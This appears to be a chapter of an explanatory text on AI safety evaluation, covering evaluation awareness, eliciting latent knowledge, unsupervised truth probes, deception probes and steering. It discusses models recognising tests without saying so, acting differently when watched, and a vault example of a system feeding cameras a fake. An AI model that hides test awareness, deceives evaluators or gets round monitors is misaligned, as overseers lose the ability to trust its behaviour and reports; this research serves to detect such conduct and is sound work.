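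These scores depend on how researchers ask. Questions that worked well for one model could do little better than chance on another, and using one fixed set for all models lowered the score by up to 8 percentage points. Some of the variation also came from which model wrote the transcript, as all the models rated real interactions involving Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those involving other models. As with any other capability, a low score for evaluation awareness may only mean that the researchers used poor questions.

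Li and colleagues measured only whether models can identify tests when asked. They treat the result as an upper limit on how well a model would recognise tests unprompted, but this assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

Researchers can also count how often models mention being tested. In Apollo Research's tests for scheming, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in up to a third of its runs. Anthropic reported that the rate rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

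However, a model may recognise a test without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this awareness inside six openly available models. They compared each model's internal values for prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and used the average difference as a probe. Given one test prompt and one real prompt, the probe had more than a 70% chance of ranking them correctly at each model's best layer. Yet on an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign that the model knew it was being tested.

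The probe may partly have detected differences in topic and style, because the real prompts came from ordinary conversations and the test prompts came from benchmarks. But if models can represent the difference between real and test prompts without mentioning it, an evaluator who reads only their replies will miss some cases in which they do. Apollo Research at least had a visible reason to distrust its tests of a Claude 4.6 model.

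### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu, working with the Alignment Research Center, wanted a way to separate policies that behave identically in tests. Their vault system includes a network that predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan. If a plan involves feeding the camera a fake, the network can predict the picture correctly only by taking the fake into account. So the network contains a fact that people need but cannot see in the picture. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the model to report such facts.

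The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to judge and hope that it also answers honestly in harder cases, which is another instance of easy-to-hard generalisation. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious whether training would produce policy A or policy B.

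They also expect the predictor's concepts to differ from a person's. A person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag", while the predictor might record what is at every point in space. A program could easily translate between those two descriptions by checking each point for the diamond. But a real network's concepts may be unfamiliar, and nobody would know which of its values to check. *ARC's first technical report*, an announcement by the Alignment Research Center, describes mapping between a model's picture of the world and a person's as the core difficulty.

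Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work even in the worst case. In their procedure, a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" describes a plausible world in which it would fail. One such counterexample, however unlikely, is enough to reject the method. Most experimenters accept a lower standard and test how well a method works on existing models.

### Searching for consistent answers

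Many of these experiments use linear probes. For a text x, let φ(x) be the list of internal values at one layer of the network. The probe calculates

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

Here θ is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a statement is true. Training adjusts only θ and b, not the network. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to decoding brain scans, except that researchers can read every value in an artificial network exactly, while a single point in a brain scan typically averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons.

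Training a probe on correct labels is no help when nobody knows the correct labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to do without them, called contrast-consistent search. (Collin Burns went on to lead the first weak-to-strong study.) The method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

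1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the network's internal values for each version, and subtract the average for all "Yes" or all "No" versions, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Train a probe that gives the "Yes" version a probability p₊ of being true and the "No" version a probability p₋, by minimising this loss:

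L = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second when one of them is close to 0.

| p₊ | p₋ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first two rows have the same loss, so the method can separate true statements from false ones without showing which group is the true one. In their tests, the researchers used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

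On average, across five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Prompts that began with wrongly answered questions did not mislead most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading prompt had changed the model's answers but left the information about the right answers intact.

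### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues also did without outside labels, but they worked with the probabilities a model gives to its answers instead of its internal values. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for a set of labels that fit together. It gives each set a score:

U = α·P − I

P is high when the model can predict each label from all the others. I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both being marked correct, and α sets the balance between P and I. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum.

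The table compares models trained on the resulting labels with models trained on correct ones.

| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Recognising misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% |

People were right about 60% of the time on the blog posts, so the method drew out an ability greater than theirs. Weak-to-strong training is meant to do the same using people's labels, but here the model did better without them. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model for a version of Claude Sonnet 4. The resulting assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels, with better results on chat and safety and worse results on maths and code.

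The method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. In a test designed to defeat it, the researchers preferred any poem that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than guessing. It would also miss an operator's more unusual wishes. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect success when the pretrained model already approximates the process that produces the correct data well. By the same reasoning, if a model has learned a consistent set of mistakes, coherence would not reveal them.

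Results have been poor in tests under less favourable conditions. Canavan and colleagues tried contrast-consistent search, a method similar to the coherence method that needs less compute, and several other techniques. When at least 99% of the computer commands in the training data were safe, as they might be in practice, no method that relied on that data had more than a 75% chance of ranking a safe sequence above a malicious one. On a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions, the methods' confidence was about as high for the opinions, which have no correct answer, as for the maths. Without correct answers to check against, people might not notice such failures until they caused harm.

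Newer methods are meant to produce explanations in words. LatentQA and Activation Oracles train a separate model to interpret a model's activations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona within the original model, which can draw directly on that model's internal states. With either approach, researchers still have to show that the explanations are true and not merely plausible.

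### Correlates of the truth

A probe may detect something that correlates with truth rather than truth itself. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that contrast-consistent search has no built-in preference for truth. Suppose h is any yes/no property of a question, coded as 1 or 0, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. A probe that outputs p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h achieves the minimum loss of zero, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0.

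The proof shows that such a probe would be optimal, but not that training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues tested probes on film reviews with added distractions. When they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, the probes' accuracy at identifying positive reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes had learned to detect the added word perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

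The Alice prompt was an extreme case, since it called her an expert whom everyone always copied. The sentiment of the review was still visible in the internal values, though less prominently, but nothing in the search method favoured it over Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same trouble distinguishing a model's own knowledge from its representation of someone else's beliefs.

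Correct labels would identify which feature a probe should use, but they are available only for questions people can answer. On those questions, the truth and what people believe mostly coincide, so the labels can't distinguish policy A from policy B inside the network any better than in behaviour. Evidence on how far labelled probes generalise is mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports reasonable generalisation from limited supervision, while *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that models' representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance.

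Even an accurate deception probe can raise mostly false alarms when deception is rare. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced a probe that caught 86.7% of deceptive replies in a role-playing test, at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary replies. Suppose 100 of a deployed model's 100,000 answers are deceptive. With the same error rates, the probe would flag about 87 deceptive answers and 999 honest ones, so only 8% of the answers it flagged would be deceptive. The probe would still be useful for choosing which answers to investigate, but not for deciding which are lies.

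### Facts that may not drive actions

A network can also contain information that doesn't affect its behaviour. For example, a probe might recover a program's length from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use length to reach its verdict.

Researchers can test whether information inside a model affects its behaviour by changing that information and observing the result, a technique called steering. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes earlier work in which shifting a model's internal values along a "truthful" direction made its answers substantially more truthful. Heidari and colleagues applied steering to evaluation awareness. In unsteered models, the probe's reading barely predicted which replies would mention a test, but pushing the internal values towards the "evaluation" side made models mention tests more often.

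This shows that the direction can affect what models write, but not that it normally does. At full strength, the push was as large as the average internal signal it was added to, and strong pushes sometimes made a model produce empty replies. Removing the direction from the internal signal and checking whether ordinary behaviour changes would better test its normal role.

ELK examines a model's internals because what the model represents can differ from what it does. If a model represents a program as unsafe and approves it anyway, its operator needs to know. But the same difference limits what a reassuring probe result can prove, since a model that represents honesty correctly may still not act honestly.

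### Probes in the weak-to-strong experiments

In their 2023 weak-to-strong experiments, Burns and colleagues combined behavioural tests with direct study of latent capabilities. On some of the language tasks, they compared three ways of using correct labels. Their probes read only the network's last layer.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the original model, trained on correct labels | 72% |
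| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe trained on correct labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on weak labels raised the probe's score from 72 to 78, closing 60% of the gap to full fine-tuning, which scored 82. Although some of the weak labels were wrong, training on them made the right answers easier for a simple probe to read. After this training, the probe also did noticeably better than the student's own answers.

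The probe result suggests that these students knew more than their answers revealed, which PGR can't show. The probe, a simple classifier, got more correct answers out of them than they gave. This is not proof, since the probe also learned from the correct labels. People supervising a superhuman model could use such a probe to study weak-to-strong training on tasks with known answers, but not to replace their own supervision on other tasks, where they would have no correct labels to train it on.

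### Which evidence to put first

AI companies prioritise behaviour, and Li and colleagues note that evaluations provide the main evidence for safety cases across the industry. This makes sense because harm comes from what a system does, a recorded failure needs little interpretation, and outside testers usually cannot access the internals of commercial models.

Christiano and colleagues give priority to finding out what a model knows internally. In their example of a guarded vault, they would still install extra cameras, but they don't want safety to depend on people continually adding sensors to catch a system that may be finding ways around them. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also questions relying on a model's reports of its own beliefs. The case that people will ultimately need access to a model's internal knowledge is persuasive, but no existing probe can provide that access.

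Others want to use each approach to check the other. Li and colleagues measured awareness by asking models, and say the limits of asking are the best argument for also studying models' internals. Burns and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, say that strong benchmark results alone won't provide enough trust for high-stakes use. Some researchers have worked on both approaches. Ajeya Cotra, for example, co-wrote the ELK report and proposed sandwiching experiments, which judge a model by its answers.

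Using both behavioural tests and probes is the best choice for now, but only if they fail in different ways. Suppose each misses 20% of dangerous models. If the misses are independent, 4% of dangerous models pass both checks, but if both checks miss the same models, 20% still pass. A probe trained on the engineers' labels may well miss the same flaws the engineers miss, so its labels should come from other experts or from cases where somebody planted the flaw.

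A more immediate use for the combination is to check whether evaluation awareness affects test results. Li and colleagues report that other researchers have changed models' safety-related behaviour by steering or removing signals linked to this awareness. A developer could run its usual tests, then repeat them with those signals suppressed. If the model behaved worse the second time, and a random change of the same size had no such effect, its good behaviour in the usual tests would no longer be good evidence of how it would behave in deployment. If nothing changed, the developer would learn less, because the steering might have missed the relevant signal.
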